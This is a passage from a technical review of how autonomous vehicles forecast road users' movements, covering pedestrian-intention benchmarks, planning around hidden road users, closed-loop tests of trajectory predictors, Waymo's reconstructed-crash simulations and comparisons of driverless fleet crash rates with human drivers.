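| Vision-language model | PIE | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
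| Both combined | PIE | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| TrEP | JAAD | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| Vision-language model | JAAD | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Both combined | JAAD | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.56 |

In Toronto, the forecasts are still surprisingly good at four seconds. In other places their scores fall most of the way to chance, and TrEP does no better than guessing at three and four seconds. The vision-language model seems to transfer somewhat better, but JAAD has only 59 test samples at four seconds, so guessing could easily score 0.63. JAAD also has different cameras and more people who cross, and Vinkestijn and You had to estimate the car's speed from the video, though they think this is unlikely to explain the drop. Whatever the cause, a good score on PIE is weak evidence that a predictor would work in a city it wasn't trained on.

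The Toronto scores may also overstate how well the model would forecast in an autonomous vehicle. When Vinkestijn and You removed the car's own speed from the list of cues, the vision-language model's F1 at four seconds fell from 0.55 to 0.38. With speed as the only cue, it was 0.56. A person was driving that car, and may have been slowing down because they expected the pedestrian to cross. If so, the model's forecast partly relied on the driver's. In an autonomous vehicle, the car's speed would only reflect what its planner had already decided.

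Vinkestijn and You argue that a vehicle needs two to four seconds of warning, because a surprised driver needs 2.5 to 3.4 seconds to stop from 30 to 70 km/h. An automated system that responds in half a second needs only 1.1 to 1.9 seconds, so the one-to-two-second forecasts in the usual test are about the right length for an emergency stop.

JAAD and PIE label pedestrians, so they contain little data on cyclists or e-scooter riders, one of whom collided with a Zoox robotaxi in 2025. A cyclist at 15 mph travels as far in one second as a pedestrian walks in nearly five. A predictor therefore has to detect the cyclist from much further away to give the same amount of warning, and parked cars often block the view.

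### Road users the vehicle cannot see

Every method so far starts from observed behaviour. A predictor cannot predict the path of someone the sensors have never detected, so a planner has to allow for undetected road users who might be there.

Forecasting a hidden road user's movement is easier if the sensors saw them before the view was blocked. *BeyondSight* (Papais et al., 2026) describes a system that keeps estimating where a hidden road user is. In one scene, another vehicle completely hides a road user. SparseDrive, a comparison system, stops tracking the hidden road user and plans a path that crosses theirs, while BeyondSight leaves more room. Papais et al. also tested 600 samples in which a hidden road user's later path came within 12 m of the planned one, and concluded that remembering hidden road users helps most in such cases.

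When nobody has been seen, the simplest rule is to drive slowly enough to stop within the distance that is visibly clear. Solving the stopping-distance formula for speed gives

highest safe speed = *a* × (√(*t*² + 2*s* ÷ *a*) − *t*)

where *s* is the sight distance, *a* the deceleration and *t* the delay before the brakes work, again half a second.

| Sight distance | Hard braking (7 m/s²) | Uncomfortable braking (1.89 m/s²) |
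|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 12 mph | 8 mph |
| 10 m | 20 mph | 12 mph |
| 20 m | 30 mph | 17 mph |
| 30 m | 39 mph | 22 mph |

This rule is enough for something standing still in the road, such as a stopped car around a bend. A hidden car in a side street keeps moving, so the autonomous vehicle also has to see far enough up that street. At 25 mph, the autonomous vehicle can still stop if it brakes 14.5 m before the other car's path, and from there it would need about 1.9 seconds to cross and clear that path. A car at 30 mph covers 26 m in that time, so the vehicle must see that at least 26 m of the side street is empty. If a wall blocks that view, the vehicle can slow to 10 mph and wait to decide whether to cross until it is less than 4 m from the other car's path, where it can see further round the corner. It then needs a clear view of 32 m, because it takes longer to cross.

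Pedestrians behind parked vehicles leave even less room. Suppose someone steps out from in front of a parked van, and the sensors detect them as they pass its side. In the worst case, the person and the front of the autonomous vehicle would reach the same spot at the same moment. The vehicle can stop in time only if its speed is below 2 × *a* × (*T* − *t*), where *a* is its braking deceleration, *t* is the delay before it brakes, and *T* is the time the person takes to cover the gap between the van and the vehicle's path. Hard braking gives these limits.

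| Gap between van and path | Person walking at 1.4 m/s | Child running at 3 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 7 mph | no safe speed |
| 1.5 m | 18 mph | no safe speed |
| 2 m | 29 mph | 5 mph |

Moving half a metre further from the van helps more than any plausible improvement in the predictor. But a vehicle that guarded against a running child at every parked van would drive at 5 mph along most city streets, and if the hidden road user could be a cyclist at 15 mph, no speed is safe even with a 2 m gap. A usable planner therefore has to assume a limit on how fast a hidden road user could be moving, or accept a small risk.

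Some of this caution is unnecessary, because what the vehicle saw earlier rules out many possibilities. If the first 30 m of a side street were empty one second ago, and a lorry has since blocked the view, a car at 30 mph could now be no closer than about 17 m. Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova (2026), in *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst*, build a planner on this reasoning. At each step, the planner works out every state a hidden road user could be in, given what the sensors have and haven't detected. It also accounts for what the vehicle will be able to see a moment later, so the vehicle can keep moving while it still has time to stop. The method guarantees that the vehicle avoids a collision under its assumptions, but the paper demonstrates it in only one simulated scene.

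This kind of planning, called contingency planning, can also save time. The planner in *Occlusion-Aware Contingency Safety-Critical Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) completed its simulated tasks up to 30% faster than the methods it was compared with, and the researchers also tried it in real-world experiments at intersections with blocked views. The planner assumes that hidden vehicles stay in their lanes, which is reasonable for a car in a side street. The researchers acknowledge that this assumption makes it poorly suited to pedestrians, who can step out almost anywhere along a row of parked cars.

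## Does better forecasting make safer driving? Simulation and replayed crashes

Most current predictors forecast the trajectories of all road users near the autonomous vehicle at once. Research teams compete to make these forecasts more accurate on recorded traffic, but greater accuracy improves safety only if it changes how the vehicle drives. Testing whether it does requires a simulator in which the vehicle acts on its forecasts, or a reconstruction of a real crash in which software replaces a human driver.

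### Six guesses for each road user

*Closing the Loop* (Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual design of a predictor. The predictor receives the recent positions and speeds of nearby road users, a map of the lanes and crossings, and the state of the traffic lights. A neural network, now usually a transformer, relates these inputs to one another, so the forecast for a car can depend on the pedestrian in front of it. The network typically produces six possible paths for each road user.

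The Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a large set of recordings made by Waymo's own cars, asks for paths up to eight seconds ahead. Argoverse 2, another common test, uses 11-second clips that cover both the past movement and the future to be forecast. *HiMAP* (2026) defines the three usual scores:

- minADE (minimum average displacement error) is the distance between the real path and the closest of the guesses, averaged over all time steps.
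- minFDE (minimum final displacement error) is the distance at the last time step only.
- The miss rate is the share of cases in which even the best guess ends too far from the real position. In Argoverse 2 the limit is 2 m.

Waymo's interaction benchmark is harder than most because the predictor has to forecast two interacting road users jointly. On the 2025 version, Waymo's own baseline, a simple LSTM, had a minADE of 1.91 m, a minFDE of 5.03 m and a miss rate of 78%. The best method in *Mode-as-Sequence* (2026) had much lower errors, at 0.77 m and 1.69 m, but its miss rate was still 38%. Differences near the top of such rankings are tiny. Bouzidi and colleagues note that only 8 cm separated the best 20 entries on a Waymo leaderboard.

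A low average error can hide a missed turn. Suppose a car approaches a junction at 5 m/s (11 mph), goes straight for five seconds and then turns left on a curve with a 10 m radius. The predictor's six guesses all have it going straight on at the same speed. After eight seconds the forecast is 10.6 m out, and the car is in a different street from the one predicted. The error was zero for the first five seconds, so the average over all eight is only 1.35 m. If the test includes nine other cars that go straight, each with an average error of 0.5 m, the overall score is 0.59 m, which looks excellent even though the predictor missed the only turn.

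Scoring only the best of six guesses also hides mistakes in the probabilities assigned to them. If one of the six had been the correct left turn, with a probability of 2%, the error for that car would have been zero. A planner that uses only the most probable path would still not have accounted for the turn.

Some newer scores include the probabilities. The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) describes one that adds (1 − *p*)² to the final error in metres, where *p* is the probability of the best guess. For the 2% turn this adds 0.96, a mild penalty for being almost certain of the wrong manoeuvre. Waymo's soft mAP (mean average precision) is stricter because it applies precision and recall to whole paths and considers the type of manoeuvre. A perfect predictor would score 1, and the leading method in *Mode-as-Sequence* scored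 about 0.30.

### Lower error, but not always better driving

Tran, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?*, put eight predictors into a closed-loop test. Their simulator uses maps of real places and fills them with cars, cyclists and pedestrians that react to the ego vehicle. They paired each predictor with two planners. The simple one treats the forecast as certain, and the more elaborate one allows for uncertainty and for other people's reactions. Each predictor drove 50 short trips in each experiment. The driving score combined average speed, smoothness and the share of time that the ego vehicle spent within 1 m of somebody else. (The elaborate planner rarely hit anything, so actual collisions would have revealed little.)

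The researchers first measured each predictor's average error on recordings from the same simulator. This error had no significant relation to the driving score. With the elaborate planner, the vehicle even tended to drive slightly better when the predictor was less accurate, though this could easily have been chance. The researchers then measured each predictor's error in the situations that arose while the vehicle was driving on that predictor's forecasts. This second error was closely related to the driving score with both planners. They calculated that using this measure instead of the first removed 77% of the mismatch between accuracy and driving for the simple planner and 70% for the elaborate one.

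In a recording, the ego vehicle follows the same path whatever the predictor forecasts. On the road, the ego vehicle brakes when the predictor forecasts that an oncoming driver will turn, and Zgonnikov and colleagues found in their driving simulator that braking makes the turn more likely. Each predictor therefore leads the vehicle into somewhat different situations, and those are where its accuracy matters.

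Computing time also affected the driving scores. With the simulator running in real time, a rule that assumes everybody keeps a constant speed and direction scored 0.75 with the elaborate planner, and a transformer scored 0.62. The rule takes about a thousandth of a second per forecast. The transformer takes 24 times as long, which leaves the planner less time to search for a good path. When the researchers ran the simulator 30 times slower, the rule scored 0.76 and the transformer scored 0.75. Simulated road users may be more predictable than real ones, which would favour simple rules.

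Bouzidi and colleagues ran a similar test with newer predictors and real traffic. They selected 50 scenes from nuPlan, which contains more than 1,300 hours of recorded driving. In every selected scene, the ego vehicle and another road user were due at the same point within three seconds of each other. The scenes included intersections, merges, lane changes and pedestrian crossings. The study compared two planners. The simple planner used only the most probable path for each road user, while the contingency planner kept several plans ready for different forecasts and delayed choosing between them. "Mini" marks a smaller version of a network.

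| Predictor | minADE on recordings | Collisions in 50 scenes, simple planner | Collisions in 50 scenes, contingency planner | Driving score, contingency planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect forecasts | 0 m | 6 | 1 | 0.88 |
| Wayformer | 0.50 m | 7 | 3 | 0.84 |
| Wayformer-Mini | 0.53 m | 5 | 2 | 0.84 |
| MTR | 0.60 m | 6 | 4 | 0.82 |
| MTR-Mini | 0.64 m | 8 | 1 | 0.85 |
| Autobot | 0.60 m | 7 | 4 | 0.79 |
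| Autobot-Mini | 1.20 m | 7 | 2 | 0.81 |
| Simple motion rules | 2.2–3.9 m | 9 | 2 | 0.75 |

The simple planner crashed in six scenes even with perfect forecasts, so a better predictor would not have prevented those crashes. Over all eight rows, it crashed 55 times in 400 runs, and the contingency planner crashed 19 times. Changing the planner cut collisions by about two-thirds, partly because the contingency planner drove about 11% slower.

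The predictors are harder to rank, because the difference between one and four collisions in 50 scenes could be chance. MTR-Mini has 86% fewer parameters than MTR and a slightly larger error, yet it did at least as well with the contingency planner. Accuracy did matter at the low end, as the simple motion rules, which ignore the map and other traffic, had the lowest driving score with the contingency planner. They had only two collisions, though, so much of the learned predictors' advantage was apparently in progress and comfort.

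All the networks except Autobot-Mini made larger errors in these scenes than on ordinary recordings. Wayformer's minADE rose from 0.50 m to 0.87 m and MTR's from 0.60 m to 0.94 m. These results suggest that benchmark scores overstate accuracy in situations where forecasts matter most.

The two studies differ on how much it matters when forecasts jump from one moment to the next, a problem that also came up with lane changes. Tran and colleagues found only a weak link between steady forecasts and driving performance. Bouzidi and colleagues found that steadiness seemed to matter for the simple planner, which had to keep replanning when the most probable path changed, and less for the contingency planner. But the traffic in their test replayed a recording and did not react to the ego vehicle, so the test lacked the feedback between vehicle and traffic that dominated the earlier study.

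Better accuracy can still go with better driving. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a Waymo study in which models of one design were given more data and computing power. As they were scaled up, their error on recordings and their failure rate in closed-loop driving fell together in a regular way. This relationship did not hold between different designs. A developer can therefore expect a more accurate version of the same predictor to drive better, but ranking different predictors by error is a poor guide to safety.

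Researchers can also train predictors in a closed loop, as *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) does. It measures collisions and distance error every half second over six seconds to find when predictors trained only on recordings begin to drift off course.

### Systems with no separate prediction stage

An end-to-end system uses one trained network to turn sensor data into a path for the ego vehicle. Researchers can't replace its predictor with a better one, so they score the planned path instead.

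Wang and colleagues at Bosch collected published results for such systems. They first compared each system's distance error, the gap between its planned path and the one a human driver took, with its closed-loop driving score. The rank correlation across seven systems was −0.36 (−1 would mean that lower error always went with a higher score, and 0 would mean no relation). With so few systems, that could easily be chance.

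A second recorded test, NAVSIM, matched the closed-loop ranking much better, with a correlation of 0.90 across eight systems. It simulates the planned path for four seconds among recorded traffic and checks whether the car collides, leaves the road or fails to make progress. Of the test's component scores, progress correlated best with the closed-loop ranking, at 0.83, while collisions correlated weakly, at 0.45. All eight systems scored between 97.8 and 99.5 out of 100 on collisions, so that score barely distinguished them.

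The closed-loop score in that comparison also measures more than safety. It comes from Bench2Drive, a simulated test with 220 short routes and 44 kinds of interactive situation. The score starts from the share of the route completed. Hitting a pedestrian multiplies it by 0.5, hitting a vehicle by 0.6 and running a red light by 0.7. Under one version of the rules, each penalty for driving too slowly also multiplies it by 0.7, so two of them lower the score slightly more than hitting a pedestrian does (0.49 versus 0.5).

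SafeDrive had the best collision score on recorded traffic but came only fifth of eight in closed-loop testing. Wang and colleagues attribute this to penalties for slow driving, which is doubtful because they mostly used the version of the rules that scores slowness separately. *WorkIng* (2026), which tested two end-to-end systems in simulated motorway roadworks, also found a trade-off between progress and safety that tests on recorded traffic could not show.

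The share of Bench2Drive routes completed without any infraction is easier to interpret. It ranges from 15% to about 71% among the 15 systems that Wang and colleagues list, so even the best system failed to finish, broke a rule or hit something on nearly three routes in ten. The routes are deliberately difficult, so these figures don't directly measure how the systems would perform in ordinary driving.

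It is much less clear whether end-to-end systems forecast other people's movements internally, and a good score on recorded driving does not prove that they do. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which a small network matched the best systems on a widely used test when given only its own vehicle's speed and acceleration. The network had no information about other road users, so it could not have forecast their behaviour.

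Good closed-loop driving is better evidence, but still indirect. A network that waits for an oncoming car may have estimated when the car will arrive, or it may have learned to wait whenever a car is within a certain distance. The distance rule works most of the time but fails when the car is unusually fast.

Some designs make the intermediate steps visible. *GRAVA* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built on a vision-language model with eight billion parameters. The model takes camera images, the vehicle's own state and a navigation command, and writes a short analysis that marks the relevant road users, gives their distance and motion, and explains how they limit what the vehicle can do. The same model then chooses a manoeuvre, which a fixed formula turns into a path.

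On the team's own closed-loop test of rare situations, the driving score was 20.5% higher with the written analysis than when the network chose the manoeuvre directly. When the researchers replaced poor analyses with better ones, the chosen paths improved substantially, so the text did influence the driving. But the experiment doesn't separate the effect of describing where a cyclist is and why that matters from the effect of forecasting where the cyclist will go. Liu and colleagues also mention DriveVLA-W0, a system that learns a world model (a network that predicts how a scene will change) before it learns to drive. This training requires forecasting, though the driving part might make little use of the forecasts.

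### Fatal crashes with a robotaxi in the driver's place

Simulated traffic may not contain the mistakes that kill people, so Waymo's researchers started from real crashes. For *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (2021), Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues looked up all 107 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017. Waymo ran a driverless taxi service in the area, and they tested the software intended for that service in February 2021.

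An outside engineering firm reconstructed the crashes from police reports, photographs, witness statements and, sometimes, the cars' data recorders. The firm did not know who wanted the reconstructions or why. The researchers excluded crashes that had too little documentation, happened on roads with speed limits above 45 mph or happened outside the area Waymo's map covered. They also did not substitute their software for motorcyclists, lorry drivers or drivers towing trailers, which left 72 crashes.

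In each crash, the initiator was the road user who made the first unexpected move, such as running a red light or turning across traffic, and the responder was the one who had to react. The labels don't imply legal blame. The researchers replaced one driver at a time with Waymo's system, which gave 52 simulations with it as the initiator and 39 with it as the responder.

The researchers shifted the robotaxi's starting point so that the two vehicles would still collide if neither reacted. Otherwise, if the original driver had been speeding, a robotaxi that kept to the limit would have reached the junction later and missed the other car by luck. They ran every simulation five times and kept the worst result.

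In the initiator's role, Waymo's system avoided all 52 crashes without any emergency manoeuvre. In the responder's role, it avoided 32 of 39 crashes and reduced the severity of four. The remaining three were unchanged because another vehicle hit the Waymo vehicle from behind.

Of the 91 simulations, 57 were at intersections, and in 36 of those the system replaced the driver who had initiated the crash. Twelve of those 36 drivers had run a red light. The system avoided these crashes by stopping, which requires no forecast of anyone's behaviour. The other 24 drivers had turned or crossed without priority, mostly by turning left in front of an oncoming car. Avoiding those crashes requires a forecast, but usually an easy one, because the other driver just kept driving.

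The 21 intersection cases in the responder's role are the better test of forecasting, because there the other driver did something unexpected.

| What the other driver did | Simulations | Avoided | Less severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran a red light | 11 | 11 | 0 |
| Crossed straight from a stop sign | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Turned left from the side | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Turned left from the opposite direction | 7 | 4 | 3 |

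The system avoided every red-light runner but only five of the nine drivers who turned left across its path. This difference is consistent with how early each manoeuvre can be recognised. A second or two before reaching the junction, a driver about to run a red light is already moving too fast to stop, whereas a left-turning driver can set off at the last moment. In the other four crashes, Scanlon and colleagues say, the system had too little time to recognise the turn and respond.

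The next table shows how much difference an earlier forecast could have made in these four crashes. The last column gives an estimate of how much sooner the robotaxi would have had to start braking to stop short of the other vehicle, assuming an initial speed of 40 mph and braking at 7 m/s².

| Crash | Impact speed, human driver | Impact speed, Waymo's system | Risk of serious injury, human → Waymo | Extra warning needed |
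|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorcycle turning from the side | 43 mph | 35 mph | 48% → 37% | 1.0 s |
| Car turning from the opposite direction | 51 mph | 29 mph | 29% → 12% | 0.7 s |
| Car turning from the opposite direction | 39 mph | 13 mph | 11% → 0.7% | 0.1 s |
| Car turning from the opposite direction | 42 mph | 24 mph | 29% → 13% | 0.5 s |

A correct forecast half a second earlier might have prevented two of the four crashes, and one second earlier might have prevented all four. But the forecast would have had to come before the turn was obvious, which means accepting some false alarms about drivers who were only waiting.

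The system also seems to have benefited from acting early in other cases. In 20 of the 32 crashes it avoided as the responder, it never steered sharply or braked harder than about 4.9 m/s², half the acceleration due to gravity. The vehicles would have collided if neither had reacted, so the system must have adjusted its driving early enough to prevent this. A good forecast, quick detection or a cautious planner could explain the early response, and the study can't separate their effects.

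Waymo's *Replaying real life* (2021) reported that the system avoided or mitigated 100% of the crashes in which it was not struck from behind. The figure is correct, but the successes include the motorcycle crash, which still happened at 35 mph.

### The comparison with an attentive driver

Many drivers in fatal crashes are drunk, tired or looking elsewhere, so outperforming them is an easy test. In a follow-up study, *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026) compared Waymo's system with a model of a driver who is sober and always watching the danger. They call this model NIEON, for "non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict". Waymo first released the results in 2022, so they apply to the software of that time, not to the current fleet.

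The modelled driver starts with an expectation, for example that the oncoming car will wait, and responds once enough surprising evidence has built up against it, rather than after a fixed reaction time. The driver then brakes at up to 8.3 m/s², with or without swerving. The researchers fitted the response delay to recordings of real near-crashes and crashes.

The comparison covers the 16 responder cases in which Waymo's system had needed an emergency manoeuvre.

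| | Waymo's system | Attentive-driver model |
|---|---|---|
| All 16 conflicts: crashes avoided | 12 | 10 |
| Nine intersection conflicts: crashes avoided | 5 | 3 |
| Reduction in serious-injury risk, all 16 | 93% | 84% |

Both the system and the model avoided every conflict with a pedestrian or cyclist and every head-on conflict. The model's six remaining crashes all involved a driver turning left across its path, and in three of them it had not begun to brake or swerve before the impact. Scanlon and colleagues attribute the system's advantage mainly to responding earlier. The system recognized turns early once they were under way, but this doesn't show that it anticipated them before they began.

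The overall difference is two crashes, too few to say how large the advantage would be in general. The comparison is also limited because the modelled driver takes over only once the conflict has begun, starting at the speed of a robotaxi that may already have slowed. Waymo's system avoided another 20 crashes before they became emergencies, and the study does not estimate how many of those an attentive human would have avoided.

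In both studies, the other driver follows the reconstructed path and never reacts. Scanlon and colleagues call this generally conservative, because real drivers often brake or swerve just before a crash. But it could also make the robotaxi look safer than it is. If the robotaxi slows early, a real driver waiting to turn might take this as a cue to go, as some did in the experiments by Zgonnikov and colleagues, and the simulations leave out this response.

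The reconstructions also leave out most of the surrounding traffic. Buildings and trees could block the simulated sensors, but a queue of cars that hid the turning driver in the real crash would usually be missing. The simulated sensors performed at their average level, without unusual failures. The system avoided some crashes only narrowly, and according to the 2021 paper, slightly different speeds or positions could have changed the outcome in either direction.

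Waymo's employees designed both studies, ran them in the company's own simulator and reported the results. The outside reconstructions limited how far they could choose favourable details, but no outsider can rerun the tests without Waymo's software. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*, by Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, describes how the company also uses the attentive-driver model in its regular safety testing. These tests put the system in thousands of simulated conflicts that other road users start. Like the replays, they can show how the system copes with known human mistakes, but crashes between human drivers contain no examples of the mistakes that only an automated vehicle would make.

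## Crash rates of driverless fleets at intersections

Crash records from driverless fleets reflect the real traffic and human reactions that simulations leave out. Most of the evidence comes from Waymo, whose cars had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles (with no human driver in the vehicle) in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta by the end of June 2026. The records show how often these cars crash, but not how much of the difference between their crash rates and those of human drivers comes from forecasting.

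### Building a human benchmark

In the peer-reviewed *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, Waymo's researchers analysed the first 56.7 million driverless miles. They took Waymo's crash data from the reports that operators must file with NHTSA under its Standing General Order, a 2021 rule on automated vehicles. For human drivers, they used police crash records and official mileage estimates from the same areas, leaving out motorways.

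The crash rates here are crashed vehicles per mile rather than crashes per mile. If two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then collide with each other, that is two crashed vehicles in 200 miles, or one per 100 miles. A robotaxi that drives 100 miles and then collides with a car outside its fleet has the same rate. Counting crashes per mile would give the human drivers one crash per 200 miles and make them look twice as safe as the robotaxi.

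The researchers also adjusted the human rate for unreported crashes. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police, so the estimated total is the reported number divided by 0.68.

A further adjustment accounts for where the cars drive. Suppose human drivers have six injury crashes per million miles in a city's centre and two in its suburbs, and do 20% of their driving in the centre (illustrative numbers). Their average rate is 2.8. If the robotaxis do 60% of their driving in the centre, the comparable human rate is 4.4. Waymo's researchers do this calculation with a grid of small map cells, weighting the human crash rate in each cell by the share of robotaxi miles driven there.

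The crash-rate comparisons don't adjust for time of day, because the official mileage figures are annual averages. Crash rates are generally higher late at night, so the comparisons would make a fleet look worse if it did a larger share of its driving at night than human drivers do.

The study found 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections than the benchmark predicted, with a 95% confidence interval of 87% to 99%.

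### The record through June 2026

Waymo has since updated the comparison with almost five times the mileage. The table shows the main types of injury crash. "Expected" is the number of crashes that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. The last column gives the reduction without the adjustment for unreported crashes.

| Crash type | Expected | Waymo | Reduction | Reduction, unadjusted |
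|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles, intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% | 95% |
| Between vehicles, lateral | 68 | 12 | 82% | 74% |
| Between vehicles, front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | 48% | 23% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 89% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 80% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% | 96% |
| All injury crashes | about 1,023 | about 182 | 82% | 74% |

At intersections, Waymo's cars had one injury crash with another vehicle about every 18 million miles, while human drivers would have had one about every 670,000 miles. A fleet with the same underlying risk as Waymo's could by chance have had anywhere from about 8 to 25 of these crashes, which would put the reduction compared with human drivers between 94% and 98%.

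Intersection crashes account for 389 of the 841 injury crashes avoided (46%), far more than any other type. Lateral crashes, which include sideswipes during lane changes, account for only 56 (7%), so Waymo's lane-change forecasts can explain only a small part of its safety record, however good they are.

The adjustment for unreported crashes can be criticized for applying one national estimate to every city. Removing it barely changes the result for intersection crashes, but cuts the estimated reduction in front-to-rear crashes by about half.

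Airbag deployments provide a check that needs no such adjustment. An airbag went off in 12 of the fleet's intersection crashes, 95% fewer than the 241 expected.

Deaths are still too rare for a firm comparison. At the human rate used in the independent study described below, average drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over 271.3 million miles, and Waymo says it doesn't yet have enough miles to report deaths separately. The nearest available measure is crashes that killed or seriously injured someone. The fleet had about three of these, compared with 58 expected.

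### Checks from outside the company

Quartz, drawing on reporting by the *Los Angeles Times*, lists three criticisms of these figures: the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped, severe crashes are few, and much of the data comes from the company or its partners.

The most thorough independent check is *Rise of the machines* by Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body. They read the reports of 736 automated-vehicle crashes from 2021 to 2024 and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police, ignoring damage to expensive sensors. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 crashes, 64 of which involved Waymo cars without a human driver.

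Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's rate for these crashes was 68% lower than that of human drivers, and its rate for crashes with injuries was 81% lower. Its rate for side-on and angle crashes, the types closest to Waymo's intersection group, was 61% lower, with an interval of 41% to 74%.

The 61% reduction found by Teoh and colleagues covers any crash serious enough to report, including angle crashes away from intersections, whereas Waymo's 96% reduction covers only injury crashes at intersections. A car that brakes hard before a side-on collision may still crash, but too slowly to injure anyone. The evidence therefore supports a near-total reduction in injury crashes at intersections, but not in minor collisions.

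The benchmarks differ too, most of all in San Francisco. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers there is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues' is 1.27. Removing the adjustment for unreported crashes lowers Waymo's figure to about 4.6. Most of the remaining difference probably comes from location, since Teoh and colleagues averaged over the whole urban area, including its quieter parts, while Waymo gave more weight to the streets where its cars drive most. The estimated benefit in San Francisco is large with either benchmark, at 90% fewer injury crashes by Waymo's estimate and about 76% fewer by the independent one.

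Empty cars also lower the injury figures, because they have no occupants to injure. Nearly half of the 64 Waymo cars were empty. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, which covers all operators that report to NHTSA, Jang (2026) estimates that empty vehicles account for about 42% of the difference between driverless and human-driven vehicles in how often a crash causes injuries. This matters less for Waymo's intersection result, because the reduction in airbag crashes at intersections is almost the same as the reduction in injury crashes, and the company points out that its airbags deploy whether or not anybody is inside.

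The independent study still relied on Waymo for its mileage. However, the company would have had to overstate its miles nearly threefold for the true reduction in its crash rate at intersections to be below 90%.

Choosing which human drivers to compare with is harder. The benchmark includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone, and Teoh and colleagues stress that beating this average doesn't make a fleet "safe". Waymo says it can't calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers, because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that condition. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) instead used human ride-hailing drivers in San Francisco, who do similar work on similar streets. It found that automated vehicles with a safety driver crashed about as often as the ride-hailing drivers. At that time, the California reports covered only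 about one million driverless Waymo miles, too few for a reliable rate of injury crashes.

### Do automated vehicles crash more when turning?

One widely reported result seems to contradict this. *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024) reports that crashes under turning conditions occur 1.98 times as often for automated vehicles as for human-driven ones. If robotaxis were twice as likely to crash while turning, they would be doing badly at the manoeuvre that needs the longest forecast.

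Abdel-Aty and Ding matched each of 548 automated vehicle crashes in California with five crashes of human-driven vehicles at the same or a similar place, on the same day of the week and at the same time of day. They then looked for features that were more common in one group than in the other. Because every vehicle in the analysis had crashed, the study describes what kinds of crashes automated vehicles have but doesn't show how often they have them.

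Suppose, for illustration, that 20% of human drivers' crashes involve a turning vehicle, which is odds of 1 to 4. Doubling the odds gives 2 to 4, so 33% of the automated vehicles' crashes would involve turning. If those vehicles also had 68% fewer crashes per mile overall, as Waymo's did in the IIHS study, their rate of turning crashes would still be 47% lower than the human rate.

Reporting rules may also inflate the share of turning crashes. California requires companies testing automated vehicles to report any damage, so a slight scrape during a turn counts, whereas few human drivers would report one to the police. The turning category also includes crashes in which another driver rear-ends an automated vehicle that is turning cautiously, which Abdel-Aty and Ding suggest as one explanation. In the same analysis, the odds that a crash was side-on were 83% lower for automated vehicles. A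 vehicle that often misjudged oncoming traffic would be expected to have more side-on crashes.

Jang examined turns across another vehicle's path separately, using a language model to sort the written crash reports into the categories that NHTSA uses for human crashes. Jang then compared the mix of crash types with a national sample. The share of crashes that involved these turns was 0.23 to 0.46 times as large for driverless vehicles as for human drivers, depending on which minor crashes the comparison left out. Jang calls this result and the one by Abdel-Aty and Ding "not directly comparable".

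Under a stricter definition of "driverless", which includes almost only Waymo cars, the range is 0.09 to 0.32. Multiplying this range by the overall crash rate from the IIHS study, which covers the same years, gives a rough estimate of 90% to 97% fewer of these crashes per mile. This agrees well with Waymo's own figure.

The estimate depends on how the language model sorted the crashes, and the model matched the official coding on crash type only 74% of the time. Jang therefore also counted every left turn or U-turn in a crash with another vehicle as a turn across that vehicle's path, which certainly overstates the number. With that count, the same multiplication gives a reduction of 74% to 79%, or 57% after Jang reweighted the human crashes to resemble the places and conditions in which automated vehicles drive. The evidence that there is a reduction is fairly secure, but its size is much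 less certain.

### Other operators

Similar rates for other US fleets are hard to calculate because the federal rule requires companies to report crashes but not miles, as IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains. Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage, but the other companies in the study did not publish theirs.

Without mileage, researchers can only compare the types of crashes. Cruise, which stopped driverless operation in October 2023, had 41 driverless crashes that Teoh and colleagues judged possibly worth reporting, and Waymo had 64. Side-on crashes made up 29% of Cruise's and 17% of Waymo's. Teoh and colleagues thought the company's own vehicle was or might have been the main contributor in 22% of Cruise's crashes and 16% of Waymo's. These differences are a reason not to assume that Waymo's results apply to every robotaxi. They don't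 show that Cruise was worse at forecasting, because they are small for such samples and 78% of Cruise's crashes were in San Francisco, where junctions are close together.

Research on Chinese fleets has used other measures. *Analysis of safety risks in mixed driving of manual and automatic vehicles* (He, Xia and Dai, 2025) examines when driverless taxis in China brake in an emergency. Emergency braking is more common than crashes, so it can reveal difficult situations sooner. But a high rate of it could mean that a fleet forecasts badly or that it reacts to danger quickly, so it isn't a substitute for a crash rate.

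### How much of the benefit could come from forecasting?

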